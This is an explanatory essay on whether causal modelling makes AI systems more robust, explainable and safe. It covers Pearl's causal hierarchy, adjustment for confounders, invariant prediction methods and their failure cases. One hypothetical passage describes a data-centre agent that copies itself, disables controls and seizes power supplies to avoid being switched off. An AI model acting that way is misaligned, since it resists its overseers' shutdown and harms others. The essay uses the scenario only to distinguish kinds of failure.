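# Would causal modelling make AI systems safer, more robust and more explainable?

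## The claims and the causal concepts behind them

Causal modelling is a family of methods for describing what causes what and using that description to work out the effects of an action. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it to estimate the effects of treatments and policies, often from records of what people did rather than from experiments. Most machine learning instead finds statistical regularities in many examples and uses them to predict new cases. Since the late 2010s, several groups of researchers have argued that AI systems also need causal models, and that these would make the systems more robust, easier to explain and perhaps safer.

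The best-known case for causal modelling comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who built much of the formal theory. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019), he named three obstacles to machine learning. Current systems perform badly in circumstances absent from their training (robustness). They cannot give reasons for their predictions, which erodes trust and makes faults hard to diagnose (explainability). They also do not understand cause and effect, which Pearl considers necessary, though not sufficient, for human-level intelligence. He claimed that causal modelling tools can overcome all three obstacles. He was blunter in a preprint of the same argument, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018), where he wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer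 a question about an intervention it had not met before, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes.

Pearl's tools need variables that someone has already defined, such as a drug, a price or a salary, but a camera provides only pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) therefore added the aim that a system should find the causal variables, and the relations between them, in raw data by itself. Their example is a finger that moves and makes a cube fall, which changes many pixel values but only the positions of two objects. They conjecture that most changes in the world are similarly local and affect few causal mechanisms at a time. If so, a system whose internal parts matched those mechanisms would have to relearn only a few parts when conditions changed.

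This was still a research programme, and Schölkopf and colleagues listed what was missing. Researchers did not agree on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, the usual benchmarks might not be able to test for them, and even for the cases that theory covered there was often no algorithm that worked at scale. They also considered the objection that one could simply train a very large model on very varied data. They granted that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often do best on benchmarks of unfamiliar data, but replied that nobody can check in advance whether the training data were varied enough, and that if they were not, the error under a new kind of change can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is about guarantees, so a large model may still do well in practice.

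Later papers repeat the promises, usually as motivation. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) opens by calling causal conclusions central to systems that are trustworthy, transparent and robust to distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use. Safety has the least support of these promises. It is not among Pearl's three obstacles. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) does call causal reasoning a critical step towards AI that is "safe, robust, human-compatible", but it states this as a belief, and its theorems are about something else.

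### Structural causal models, interventions and confounders

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that says how the variable's value comes from its direct causes and from noise. In the notation of Bareinboim and colleagues, each equation has the form

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $v_i$ (its "parents") and $u_i$ for background factors outside the model. A probability distribution over the background factors completes the model. The arrow in the equation matters. Anyone may rearrange an ordinary equation, but this one runs one way only: rain makes mud, and mud does not make rain. A causal graph is the diagram of such a model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It shows which variables enter which equation and leaves out the exact functions.

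A dice game shows how these concepts relate. Someone rolls two dice, $U_1$ and $U_2$, out of sight and reports only their sum, $X = U_1 + U_2$, and their difference, $Y = U_1 - U_2$. Before any report, the probability that the difference is zero is 1/6. If the honest report of the sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference must be zero.

Now suppose the reporter decides to announce 2 whatever the dice show. This is an intervention, written $do(X = 2)$. It replaces the equation for $X$ with a constant and leaves every other equation alone. The dice have not changed, so the probability of a zero difference is back at 1/6. The sum is evidence about the difference but has no effect on it, so $P(Y=0 \mid X=2) = 1$ while $P(Y=0 \mid do(X=2)) = 1/6$.

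The dice are confounders, common causes of the sum and the difference. They make the two statistically dependent, so each carries information about the other, although neither causes the other. Hidden confounders are a persistent concern in the field. Schölkopf and colleagues use a version of the model in which the noise terms of different equations are independent, which amounts to assuming that there are no hidden confounders. Bareinboim and colleagues allow equations to share noise terms, as in the dice game, but some questions then cannot be answered from the data.

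### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the levels with a medical example. The first level is association, $P(y \mid x)$, such as how likely heart failure is given a patient's blood pressure. Answering this needs only observed frequencies. The second is intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, such as how that probability would change if a doctor persuaded the patient to exercise. This needs only the causal graph and some probabilities. The third is the counterfactual, such as whether this patient, who did have heart failure, would have avoided it by starting to exercise a year earlier. A counterfactual concerns one particular case and a past that did not happen, and it needs the full equations, including the noise.

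A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations. But a model that can answer questions about associations can't generally answer ones about interventions, and one that can answer both can't generally answer counterfactual questions. For example, sales records show what customers did when the price was high, but the shop had reasons for raising the price at those times, and customers may react differently if it doubles the price tomorrow.

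Experiments also have limits. They cannot always show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment, as an example from Bareinboim and colleagues illustrates. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. In one possible world, the drug has no effect and chance determines who survives. In another, half the patients have a trait that means they survive only if they take the drug, and the other half survive only if they don't. Both worlds would produce the same trial results. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died without it in the first world and survived without it in the second.

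Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such cases are typical. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states, roughly, that if a structural causal model were drawn at random, the probability that its lower-level facts would settle all its higher-level facts is zero. Assumptions from outside the data, usually in the form of a causal graph, help with this problem, but more data of the same kind or more computing power does not. The hierarchy remains standard. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes it as a foundational lens while restating it in the rival vocabulary of potential outcomes.

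Pearl drew a strong conclusion about AI from the hierarchy. A system that optimises some property of its observed data without reference to the world outside them stays on the first level, however sophisticated it is. The conclusion follows, but two important kinds of system do not fit the description. Reinforcement learning agents act and see the results, so they gather data about interventions. Language models learn from text, which is full of reports of experiments and of people's reasoning about what might have been. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl after the release of GPT-4 whether his assessment had changed, and Pearl said it had. The forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes his answer that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". The theorem still holds, because it concerns what observational data can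 settle, and such text is not observational data in that sense. It does not settle whether a system that has read about causes can reason reliably about new ones, which is an empirical question.

### A worked example: drug, sex and recovery

Pearl (2011), in *Simpson's Paradox*, gives figures for eighty patients, half of whom chose to take a drug.

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
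| All patients | 20 of 40 recovered (50%) | 16 of 40 recovered (40%) |
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Overall, the patients who took the drug did better by ten percentage points, but they did worse by ten points among the men and by ten points among the women. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A doctor who relied on the raw rates would have to withhold the drug from every patient known to be a man or a woman, yet prescribe it to anyone whose sex was not recorded.

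Suppose that sex ($Z$) influences both who takes the drug ($X$) and who recovers ($Y$), that the drug influences recovery, and that nothing else connects them. The causal graph then has three arrows: $Z \to X$, $Z \to Y$ and $X \to Y$. The joint probability splits into one factor per equation, $P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x, z)$. An intervention that gives everyone the drug deletes the middle factor, because patients no longer choose for themselves. Summing what remains over both values of $Z$ gives the adjustment formula:

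$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X=x, z)\,P(z)$$

The raw recovery rate is the same sum with $P(z \mid x)$ in place of $P(z)$, and this difference accounts for the whole error. Three quarters of those who took the drug were men, who recover more often with or without it, so the raw rate for the drug is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. But men make up only half of the eighty patients. With the right weights, the recovery rate would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% if everyone took the drug and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% if nobody did, so the drug does harm.

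Now suppose that the eighty records stay the same, but $Z$ stands for the patient's blood pressure after treatment, high or low, and the drug works partly by changing it. The arrow between $X$ and $Z$ now points the other way. Comparing patients with equal blood pressure would hide part of the drug's effect, so the correct figures are the raw ones, 50% against 40%, and the doctor should prescribe the drug.

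Whether a variable came before or after the treatment is not enough to decide whether to adjust for it. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows that a variable $Z$ may precede the treatment and still need to be left unadjusted, if one hidden factor influences both $Z$ and the treatment while a second influences both $Z$ and recovery. The two hidden factors are unrelated, but comparing patients with equal $Z$ links them, much as two independent coin tosses become linked once we learn that at least one landed tails. The back-door criterion uses the causal graph to decide when adjustment works. A single variable $Z$ satisfies it if $Z$ is not an effect of the treatment and adjusting for $Z$ blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment.

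The conclusion therefore depends on the graph, which these data cannot test. Observational data can refute a graph only where it omits an arrow. For instance, the chain $X \to Z \to Y$ implies that $X$ and $Y$ are independent among cases with equal $Z$, though the reversed chain $X \leftarrow Z \leftarrow Y$ implies the same and so passes the same test. In the drug example, an arrow connects every pair of variables, so any table of numbers would fit the graph. Pearl describes the procedure as an engine that takes in assumptions, a question and data, and returns a formula, an estimate and a measure of how well the assumptions fit the data. For the drug example, it can return no measure of fit.

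We know from common sense that no drug changes a patient's sex, but common sense does not rule out that another factor, such as severity of illness, also influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. If it does, the adjusted figures would be wrong too, and this would not be visible in the table. A randomised trial could reveal the drug's average effect because it supplies data from the second level.

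### What the seven tools do

The adjustment just made is an example of the second of Pearl's seven tools, a calculus for determining whether we can answer a question about an intervention from observational data, and with what formula. If no formula exists under the stated assumptions, the calculus returns failure. His other tools extend the same scheme. One encodes assumptions in a graph, so that a reader can inspect them and a machine can derive any testable consequences. Another determines whether we can answer a counterfactual question about an individual from the available data. A related tool, mediation analysis, separates the direct effect of a cause from the part that passes through an intermediate variable. Explanations depend on both of these. Two more tools deal with data from the wrong population and data with gaps. The last searches for graphs that are compatible with a dataset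 and, in favourable circumstances, narrows them down enough to answer the question.

Pearl's argument about robustness relies on the tool for handling data from the wrong population. He argues that when conditions change, observed associations shift, and many different changes in the underlying mechanisms could have produced the same shift. The associations alone are therefore not enough to identify which mechanism has changed and which of a system's knowledge still holds. If the system also has a causal graph and information about where in the graph the change occurred, it can sometimes compute the corrected answer.

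Pearl writes that the validity of every inference depends critically on the assumed structure, and that a wrong graph which fits the data as well as the true one can lead to substantial errors. He also exempts prediction, diagnosis and recognition from the limits he describes, because interventions and counterfactuals play a secondary role there. Those three tasks account for a large share of machine learning use. He supports the claim that causal tools overcome all three obstacles with theorems and worked examples, but reports no trial comparing learning systems with and without the tools. The mathematics shows that one can compute the answer given the right graph and suitable data, but not how often an AI system would have both.

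### Three things that go by the name of causal modelling

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using one name for three activities.

In the drug example, a person who knows the subject draws the graph, and an algorithm does the rest. Epidemiologists work this way, and Pearl's tools are best suited to this approach. The graph shows the assumptions, so a colleague can object to a particular arrow. The method needs a manageable number of variables with agreed meanings, and anything the experts have wrong will also be wrong in the graph.

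Schölkopf and colleagues want systems to learn causal representations from data, working out both the variables and the arrows between them. This could extend causal modelling to images, video and robotics, where nobody could write the graph by hand. But a learned graph is not automatically as open to inspection as an expert's, because its variables have no labels. Someone still has to find out what each variable stands for and whether the arrows are right.

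In a causal analysis of the AI system itself, the variables are the internal quantities of a neural network, or the observations, actions and rewards of an agent. An investigator changes one variable and records what happens to the others. An engineer can run the same network twice on the same input with a single internal value altered, which largely removes a major obstacle in medicine, where nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. The hard part is finding internal quantities that mean something to a person. The system doesn't need a causal model of its own for this kind of analysis, because even a network that has learned only correlations is a mechanism with causes and effects inside it.

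Evidence for one of these activities is poor evidence for another. For example, a hospital may have an excellent expert graph of heart disease and also a diagnostic network that nobody understands.

### Ordinary and catastrophic failures

"Safer" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean having fewer ordinary failures, which are bounded errors of a deployed system that people can notice and correct. Schölkopf and colleagues mention a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. The system was less accurate in Thai clinics because of socio-economic conditions there. A patient can lose their sight because of such an error, but it happens one patient at a time, an eye specialist can catch it, and the clinic can stop using the system while engineers repair it.

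A catastrophic failure is large-scale and possibly irreversible harm from a capable system, through its own actions or through misuse. Suppose a company puts a very capable agent in charge of its data centres and rewards it for keeping them running. The agent works out that the most likely cause of an interruption is someone with the authority to switch it off. It copies itself to machines elsewhere, disables the controls, and then seizes the power supplies that the machines depend on, depriving everyone else who needs them.

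The Thai detector failed because its training had not prepared it for the conditions it encountered, and a better model of what produces the images and the disease might have helped. But the agent in the data centre is already right about what would interrupt it and what would prevent that, and a more accurate causal model would make its plan more likely to succeed.

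## Predicting from causes to withstand distribution shift

Systems that fail under unfamiliar conditions have often learned a spurious correlation, a statistical link that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network can do well by relying on the landscape. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

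Causal modelling offers a way to work out which links will break. Suppose we want to predict a crop's yield, and soil moisture is one of its direct causes. Moisture affects growth through the plant's biology, which works the same way whether the water comes from rain or a hose. But the link between rainfall and yield weakens when farmers irrigate their fields, and the link between yield and the farmer's income changes with the market price. If we predict yield only from its direct causes, changes in irrigation or prices can't make the predictions less accurate.

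Soil moisture is a causal feature here, meaning an input that is a cause of the quantity we want to predict, while income is an anti-causal feature, meaning an effect of that quantity. An environment is a setting from which data come, such as a region, a hospital or a year. A relation is invariant if it stays the same across environments.

### The worst-case guarantee

Let $X$ be all the available features and $X_S$ the direct causes of $Y$ among them. Suppose that

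$$Y = f(X_S) + N$$

where the noise $N$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of $X_S$. The environments are all the distributions that can result from interventions on the features. The claim is that $f$ has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor:

$$f = \arg\min_g \; \max_e \; \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big]$$

The proof is short. The only error $f$ makes is the noise, so its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$ in every environment. Any other predictor $g$ differs from $f$ for some feature values $x$. In one of the permitted environments, an intervention sets all the features to $x$. The effects of $Y$ then contain no information about $Y$, because $Y$ no longer influences their values, and the mean squared error of $g$ is $\sigma^2 + (f(x_S) - g(x))^2$. Every other predictor therefore does worse than $f$ in at least one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues state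 a slightly more general version, in which the noise variance may also change within a finite range.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. One is that the features include every direct cause of $Y$. If a missing cause also influences one of the measured causes, it is a confounder, and the relation we learn from the data will change when someone intervenes on the measured cause. A missing cause that is unrelated to the others merely adds noise as long as its distribution stays the same.

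The mechanism that produces $Y$ must also stay fixed. A new crop variety would change it, as would a new treatment if $Y$ were recovery from a disease. Finally, the shift must be an intervention on the features. If a hospital starts to admit only severe cases, it selects patients by their outcome, which can change the relation between $Y$ and its causes without any intervention on the features.

### A worked example

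Suppose $X_1$ has variance 1 and causes $Y$, which causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

All the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, and both noise terms have variance 1. This is a special case of an example from Arjovsky and colleagues. The causal predictor is $\hat{Y} = X_1$. Its error is $N_Y$, so its mean squared error is 1. The best predictor on the training data uses both features, with weights of one half:

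$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2 = X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(N_Y + N_2)$$

Its error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(N_Y - N_2)$, which has a mean square of ¼ + ¼ = ½. Including $X_2$ therefore halves the mean squared error, because $X_2$ contains information about $N_Y$ that $X_1$ lacks. The table below shows how the two predictors perform when something changes after training.

| Change after training | Error using $X_1$ alone | Error using both |
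|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ shifts by any amount | 1 | 1/2 |
| $X_2$ shifts by $b$ | 1 | 1/2 + $b^2$/4 |
| $Y$'s own equation shifts by $a$ | 1 + $a^2$ | 1/2 + $a^2$/4 |

When $X_2$ shifts, the causal predictor does better only if $b^2$ exceeds 2, so the shift must be larger than about 1.4. That threshold is less than one standard deviation of $X_2$, which is about 1.7. But if only half of the places that use the system experience the shift, $b^2$ must exceed 4 for the causal predictor to do better on average.

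The causal predictor does worse in every other row, including the last one, where a shift in $Y$'s own equation breaks the assumption that its mechanism stays fixed. $X_2$ is useful there because it responds to the change in $Y$, while $X_1$ does not. Whether to use only causes therefore depends on which equations we expect to change, and by how much.

### Anchor regression

The proof of the guarantee relied on an environment in which someone sets every feature from outside to whatever value hurts most. If we can put a limit on the shift, a compromise does better. Suppose we give $X_2$ a weight of $v$ and $X_1$ a weight of $1 - v$. When $X_2$ shifts by $b$, the error is

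$$(1-v)^2 + v^2(1 + b^2)$$

which is smallest at $v = 1/(2 + b^2)$. If $b^2$ is at most 2, the best weight on $X_2$ is one quarter and the worst-case error is ¾, whereas both of the predictors in the table have a worst-case error of 1. The best weight approaches zero as the limit grows, but it never reaches zero for a finite limit. So in this example, the purely causal predictor is optimal only if the shift could be arbitrarily large.

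Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues developed, turns this compromise into a method. It requires an anchor, an observed variable such as the year or the hospital that influences the system from outside and that nothing in the system influences. For a linear predictor with weights $\beta$, let $r = Y - X^\top\beta$ be the prediction error and $r_A$ the part of it that we could predict linearly from the anchor. If the anchor is a hospital's identity, $r_A$ is the average error at that hospital. The method chooses the weights that minimise

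$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - r_A)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_A^2\big]$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary regression, which minimises average error. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalises errors that vary with the anchor. The minimised quantity equals the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as the anchor's shifts in training, up to a strength that $\gamma$ determines. In the worked example, if an anchor with mean zero shifts $X_2$ with variance $\delta^2$, the weight on $X_2$ is $1/(2 + \gamma\delta^2)$, which falls towards zero as $\gamma$ rises.

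The user has to choose $\gamma$, which means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than past ones. The method doesn't protect against shifts in directions in which the anchor never moved the data. If the anchor also influences $Y$ directly, a very large $\gamma$ need not lead to the causal predictor.

### Invariant causal prediction

The causal predictor is easy to write down in the worked example because we know the equations. In practice, someone has to find out which features are causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reverse the argument for invariance to do this. If the direct causes have an invariant relation with $Y$, then we can look for sets of features with an invariant relation and treat them as candidates. In the linear case, their algorithm works as follows:

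1. Take a set of features, fit a linear regression of $Y$ on them to the data from all environments, and test whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Repeat this for every possible set of features, including the empty set, and keep the sets that pass.
3. Report the features that appear in all of the sets that passed.

Suppose we apply this to two environments that differ only in the average level of $X_1$. The empty set fails because the average of $Y$ also differs. $X_2$ alone fails because regressing $Y$ on it accounts for only part of that difference. $X_1$ alone and the pair $X_1$ and $X_2$ both pass, because the relation between $Y$ and both features is the same in each environment. $X_1$ is the only feature in both passing sets, which is the right answer.

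Now suppose the environments differ only in the level of $X_2$. $Y$ then has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes and the algorithm reports nothing. The same happens with data from a single environment.

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that all the reported features are direct causes. The true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it passes, it must contain every reported feature, because the method reports only the features common to all passing sets. The user doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments. But the guarantee requires that nobody intervened on $Y$ itself and that the user didn't define the environments by $Y$ or anything $Y$ influences.

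The algorithm is certain to find all the causes only if the environments are varied enough. Peters and colleagues show that a separate intervention on every feature is sufficient, although a single intervention on the right cause can be enough. The number of possible sets is also a problem, since twenty features have about a million subsets. Discarding the features that predict poorly beforehand reduces this number but weakens the guarantee. Peters and colleagues also extend the approach to some cases with hidden confounders, but in those cases ordinary regression can't find the right weights and the tests are much harder to compute.

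### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction needs features that could plausibly be causes, and individual pixels are not. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a method that learns the features as well. It looks for a representation $\Phi$, which is a function that turns the raw input into features, and a predictor $w$ that uses those features. The same $w$ must be the best possible one in every training environment:

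$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi), \quad \text{where } R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \text{ for every environment } e \text{ and every other predictor } v$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The original version of the worked example, in which $X_1$ and $N_Y$ both have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in another, shows why the constraint should help. If we use only $X_1$, its best weight is 1 in both environments. If we use both features, the best weight on $X_2$ is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. No single predictor using both features is best in both environments, so the constraint excludes the representation that contains them both.

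Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step of training. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole predictor and $w$ is a single number that multiplies its output. The penalty is zero if a slight rescaling of the output would not reduce the error in any environment. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

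Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on a modified set of handwritten digits. They assigned one label to the digits 0 to 4 and another to 5 to 9, then changed a quarter of the labels at random. They also coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 75% possible without using colour.

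They also proved a guarantee for the linear case. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation has $r$, then invariance across at least $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied training environments implies invariance across all environments. With 100 input dimensions and a 50-dimensional representation, the guarantee requires at least 52 environments. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear representations.

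### How invariant risk minimisation can fail

The method can fail to remove spurious features unless there are more training environments than spurious features, according to a result from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) described in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022). With too few environments, it can treat a coincidence as an invariance.

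A variant of the worked example shows how this happens. Suppose $Y$ has two effects, $X_2 = aY + N_2$ and $X_3 = bY + N_3$, where each noise term has variance 1. In one training environment $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and in the other $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. Neither effect has a stable relation with $Y$, but their sum is $3Y$ plus noise in both environments. A representation made of $X_1$ and this sum satisfies the constraint, and its training error is 0.18, compared with 1 for $X_1$ alone. In a new environment where $a$ and $b$ are both −1, its error rises to 4.4, while the error of $X_1$ alone stays at 1. A third training environment in which $a$ and $b$ are both 1 would have ruled out this representation, because the sum there is $2Y$ plus noise.

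Having more environments than spurious features is not always enough. Kamath and colleagues raise this doubt in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), and a small example shows how the method can fail. Suppose $X_2 = aY + N_2$ is the only effect of $Y$. In one environment $a = 1$ and the noise has variance 3, and in the other $a = 2$ and the noise has variance 1. Consider the predictor $\hat{Y} = 0.2X_1 + 0.4X_2$. Rescaling it would not reduce the error in either environment, so its penalty is zero. Its errors are 1.0 and 0.2, while the causal predictor's error is 1 in both environments. It therefore has a lower objective value than the causal predictor for any $\lambda$. If the relation then reverses, so that $X_2 = -Y + N_2$ with a noise variance of 1, the error of $\hat{Y}$ rises to 3.56.

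A more exact penalty would not help here. Because the variables are Gaussian, this predictor also satisfies the original constraint if we treat its output as the representation. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which requires more than two environments in this case.

Several repairs add conditions. Salaudeen and Koyejo mention variants that constrain higher-order statistics of the data and so need fewer environments. Their own method learns one representation whose relation with $Y$ is invariant and another whose relation with $Y$ may differ between environments. Within each environment, the two must be independent among cases with the same $Y$, and together they must predict $Y$ as well as the full input does. These requirements exclude the misleading predictor above, because no second linear combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is independent of it given $Y$ in both environments.

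They prove that these conditions recover all of the causes and none of the effects if the input consists of direct causes and direct effects of $Y$. Recovering all of the causes matters because a representation with only some of them can look invariant in training and then fail when a missing cause shifts. The method can still confuse causes with effects if the effects happen to have a stable relation with $Y$ in the training environments. The original guarantee was also restricted to linear models, and *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) addresses this gap with a causal approach to the nonlinear case.

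### When the outcome causes the features

Doctors usually reason from effects to causes, because diseases produce symptoms. If every feature is an effect of $Y$, a predictor restricted to direct causes of $Y$ has no features to use and must give every patient the same answer. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, call such a predictor vacuous.

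The stable relation in these problems runs from $Y$ to $X$. Suppose a disease causes a symptom in 90% of the people who have it, and 10% of healthy people have the symptom for other reasons. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of having the disease. In a general practice where one patient in ten has the disease, the chance is only 50%. The disease causes the symptom at the same rate in both places, but the best prediction changes with the disease's prevalence. If we know the new prevalence, we can correct the prediction with Bayes' rule instead of discarding the symptom.

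In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) work out which kind of invariance suits which problem. They consider shifts in which a nuisance factor influences the input but not $Y$, and a hidden common cause of that factor and $Y$ varies, changing the association between them. For example, lighting, camera condition and the use of eye drops all affected the photographs in the Thai clinics that used the retinopathy detector. If staff leave the lights on more often for patients with poor eyesight, brightness becomes associated with disease. Wang and Veitch prove that such problems have one of three causal structures.

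| Causal structure | Example | What stays the same across environments | Does it make predictions robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y$ causes the features | Retinal disease from a photograph | The stable features, among cases with equal $Y$ | Yes, if the frequency of $Y$ changes little |
| The features include causes and effects of $Y$ | Disease from a large set of medical tests | $Y$, among cases with equal stable features | Yes |
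| The features influence $Y$, and a hidden factor influences both $Y$ and the nuisance | Whether readers find a product review helpful | The overall distribution of the stable features | Not without further assumptions |

Invariant risk minimisation fits the second row. In the first row, a change in the frequency of $Y$ usually means that no single predictor is best in every environment, so the method's constraint has no useful solution. Wang and Veitch fix this by weighting the training examples so that each outcome is equally common in every environment. This weighting changes the causal structure that the method assumes, yet practitioners often already use it without reporting it, as if it were a harmless technical step. Enforcing the wrong kind of invariance can make a system depend more on the nuisance factor.

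It is not always obvious which row applies. Wang and Veitch classify the coloured digits as a case where $Y$ causes the features, and show that invariant risk minimisation fails on a simplified version when label frequency varies between environments. But Arjovsky and colleagues created each label from the digit, which would make the digit's shape a cause of the label. They also argue that recognising objects in images is usually a causal problem, because human annotators choose a label by looking at the pixels. On this view, the causal structure of a medical dataset depends on where its labels came from. If a specialist labelled a scan by looking at it, the scan caused the label, but if the label came from a biopsy, the disease caused both.

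Jiang and Veitch offer a method for problems where $Y$ causes the features. It learns a stable predictor and a separate representation of the unstable information, and encourages the two to be independent among cases with the same $Y$. A few labelled examples from a new environment are then enough to learn how to use the unstable information there. The method protects against a narrower set of changes than the worst-case guarantee does, because it allows only the hidden common cause to vary. This restriction lets the predictor use effects of $Y$ as well as causes.

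### The price of discarding information

Discarding non-causal features does no harm if the causes already contain all the information that those features have about $Y$. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) study such a setting in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, where the spurious features are correlated with $Y$ but add no information about it once the causal features are known. The danger in this setting is that a method will discard causal information by mistake.

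Vuong and colleagues identify two conditions that any successful method must meet. Its predictor must be the best possible one in every training environment, and its representation must preserve all the causal information in the input. Other conditions would guarantee success, such as training environments that cover every combination of causal and spurious features, but nobody can verify these with only a few environments. Vuong and colleagues argue that existing methods are designed to achieve such guarantees and may violate the necessary conditions in the process. They suggest this is why the methods often fail to beat ordinary training on benchmarks.

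In the worked example, by contrast, even a perfect method doubles the error when nothing shifts, because it discards $X_2$, which contains information about $Y$ that $X_1$ lacks. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loss of accuracy when people respond to the system that judges them. Its example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income influences repayment, while education is only correlated with it, because socio-economic status influences both education and repayment. If the bank rewards education, applicants may obtain qualifications that don't improve their ability to repay.

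Góis and colleagues split the bank's expected loss after applicants have responded into three parts. The first is randomness in repayment that nobody could predict. The second, the incomplete-information error, arises because the classifier's features contain incomplete information about the hidden factor. The third, the transfer error, arises because the bank trained its classifier on data from before applicants responded.

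A classifier that uses only causal features has no transfer error, because the relation between income and repayment has not changed. Its incomplete-information error is at most the entropy of the hidden factor, a measure of how uncertain that factor is. For a factor with two possible values, the entropy is at most one bit. A classifier that uses all the features may have a smaller incomplete-information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

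Under stronger assumptions, the causal classifier can avoid all errors. The bank must set its income requirement high enough that anyone who meets it will repay, whatever their hidden circumstances, and every applicant whose outcome is uncertain must be able to reach that income. In simulations, the best classifier gave less weight to the spurious feature as applicants became willing to spend more on changing their features, and eventually gave it none.

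These results compare a bounded loss with one that could be arbitrarily large, so they don't imply that the causal classifier will do better against the responses a bank actually faces. The model also has no arrow from socio-economic status to income, which is implausible for real applicants. If it had one, part of the observed link between income and repayment would come from that hidden factor and would no longer hold for people who raised their income to get a loan.

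## How causal predictors perform on real data

The worst-case guarantee favours causal features when shifts are large enough, so their practical value depends on which shifts actually occur. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examined this on sixteen prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The tasks include predicting whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or will die in hospital. All the data are tables with columns such as age or education. Fourteen tasks come from TableShift (Gardner and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that measures how well models for such tables perform under distribution shift.

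### Sorting the features

Nobody knows the true causal graph for these tasks, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, relying on published research, government health agencies and a medical practitioner. In the diabetes task, where the environments are groups of people of different races, they sorted the features as follows.

| Group | Rule | Diabetes features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly influences the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
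| Arguably causal | All of the above, plus features whose influence is plausible but uncertain or may run both ways | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly influences it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attack, stroke, health insurance |

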